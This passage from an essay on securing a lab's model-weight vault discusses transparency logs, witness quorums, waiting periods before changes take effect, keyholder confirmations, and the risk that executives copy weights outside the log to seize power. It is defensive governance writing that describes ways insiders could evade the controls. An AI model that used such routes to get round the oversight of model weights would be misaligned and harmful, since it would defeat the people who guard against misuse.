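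If a witness has signed the university's seven-entry log, it will refuse to sign the vault's version because the two logs are the same size but have different roots. The vault can require cosignatures before it acts on an entry, so the operator has to choose which log to submit. Cloudflare's record of Meta's key bundles serves a similar purpose. Running a witness takes little expertise because it doesn't have to interpret the entries.

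A single witness might collude with the lab, so the vault should require several. If it requires three of five, any two groups of three share at least one member, as with Apple's HSMs, so the operator could get both logs signed by corrupting only that member. If the vault and the university each required four of five, any two groups would share at least three members, and the operator would have to corrupt all of them.

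This works only if the vault and the university rely on the same witnesses. Otherwise, as a participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, pointed out, a log could show different trees to two separate sets of witnesses, and nobody would notice. The lab's operator must therefore also be unable to change the list of witnesses without others' approval. The vault could protect this list with the same old-and-new quorum rule as the list of keyholders.

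The operator might also show the university an old root and withhold the latest entries. Dated cosignatures help because an honest witness that has signed a log with seven entries will not later sign one with six. If the university requires cosignatures from the past hour, it can tell that an honest witness had not signed a longer log before the date on its cosignature. The witness protocol does not specify how to ensure in general that people who inspect a log see the same entries as those who rely on it.

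### Microsoft's log of its own software

Microsoft uses CCF to run a public log of signed software for some of its cloud services, including Azure Managed HSM. Customers can't vote on that service's updates, but they can look for the corresponding log entries. These entries give people outside a lab some evidence about the cloud company as well as about the lab.

IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) reports on a review of almost seven weeks that Microsoft commissioned. The security firm's consultants found that the service must record a code change before the new code can run. They considered the system robust, but discovered a typing error that prevented CCF from fully checking attestation data. Microsoft fixed the error. Such an error could undermine every vote on software, since nodes use attestation to recognise approved versions.

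The review did not cover the hardware or the initial setup. IOActive warned that someone who started the service with compromised hardware and software might later make malicious changes that looked legitimate in the log. Google's vault had a similar weakness. An outsider who joins the lab's arrangement a year after the setup would need records of how it was done, or the setup would have to be repeated.

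### Time to object

In Microsoft's instructions for re-keying, an accepted proposal takes effect immediately, so the university would read about a change too late to object. The vault could instead wait a week after a change appears in the log before applying it, much as DNS resolvers wait 30 days before they trust a new root key.

The vault could use the witnesses' dated cosignatures to measure the waiting period. Suppose the witnesses sign a log containing the change on 3 March. The vault would apply the change only after receiving their cosignatures on a later version of the log, dated 10 March or after. The operator could lengthen the wait by withholding these cosignatures, but an honest witness would not help shorten it by signing with a future date.

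The outsiders also need a way to act during the week. If any one of them could cancel a change, a difficult keyholder could block every repair, so the lab might let any two outsiders cancel a change and let each one extend the wait once. The extension would help if the operator announced a change on 23 December, when the university was closed.

If a thief steals the agency's signing key, leaving it active for a week is risky. The vault could let any two keyholders suspend a key immediately but keep the threshold at three. A suspension might prevent the lab from loading its model, but it would not give the executives an extra vote. Replacing the key would still take the full week. The agency would have to keep its right to object during the suspension, or the executives could suspend its key just before a vote on a change it was likely to oppose.

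Two people should also be able to stop all unlocking immediately if they suspect someone is copying the weights. Allowing a stop without delay is much safer than allowing the threshold to be lowered without delay, because the lab can reverse a mistaken stop.

### Regular confirmation by every keyholder

An expiry date makes a quorum meet regularly, but the same three keyholders can renew the list for years without the other two. If the agency's keyholder retired, the executives and the audit firm could carry on without telling anyone. Sigstore expects its keyholders to be available for scheduled signings two or three times a year, according to a Sigstore manual. The lab could go further and ask each keyholder by name for a monthly confirmation.

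Each keyholder would sign a short statement listing the current keyholders, the threshold, the approved software and the log's latest root. CCF asks new members for something similar when they sign the digest, and existing members could sign again in the same way. If the five statements gave different roots for the same number of log entries, the keyholders would know that someone had shown them different logs. They would have to exchange the statements directly, because the operator could alter anything sent through the lab's systems.

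It is less obvious what the vault should do when a statement is missing. If it stopped all unlocking, one sick keyholder could halt the lab's work, and an unhappy one could threaten to halt it. If it did nothing, keyholders would soon stop making the statements. A reasonable compromise would be to continue ordinary unlocking but freeze all changes to keyholders, thresholds and software until the keyholder confirmed or the others replaced that keyholder after a delay.

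Confirmation also requires attention, and a busy partner at the audit firm may sign twelve statements a year without reading any of them. The firm's own software could compare each statement with the previous one and show only the differences, so an unexpected new name would stand out.

### Copies that no log records

The main objection to these measures is that a log records only what happens through the logged system. If an executive copies the data key during a legitimate loading, uses leftover training files or gathers three old key shares, the vault's log will not show it, even though the log is complete and correct.

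A clean log could even do harm if outsiders who have seen two years of orderly entries stop asking about the servers, where the main danger is.

The objection about copying is correct, and adding witnesses or delays to the log does not answer it. But if the vault releases data keys only for logged requests, every release has an entry with a time, a machine and a software version. If the log lists 40 releases in a year, the outsiders know which machines and software to inspect. They can also refuse the next request from a machine they were not allowed to inspect. This reply does not apply to unencrypted training files.

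Logging also removes the options that are easiest to explain away, such as lowering a threshold, which an administrator can do in a minute and call maintenance. Extracting a key from an isolated area takes altered software or physical work on a processor, and probably helpers who understand what they are doing. An executive would find it harder to give them an innocent reason, and any of them might report it. This is probably the best reply, although it depends on the isolated area being hard to break into.

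A stolen copy of the weights also goes out of date. If an executive copies a model in March and the lab finishes a new one in September, keeping lasting control means copying again and risking discovery again. But the March model may already be capable enough for the executive's purpose, and a plan to seize power might take less than six months.

Finally, a copy needs hardware to run on. A thousand copies of the two-terabyte model would need more than 25,000 H100 chips, and the staff who allocate computing capacity would probably notice if that many were missing. The outsiders could ask for the allocation records as well as the vault's log, though they might still overlook one copy running on a few dozen chips.
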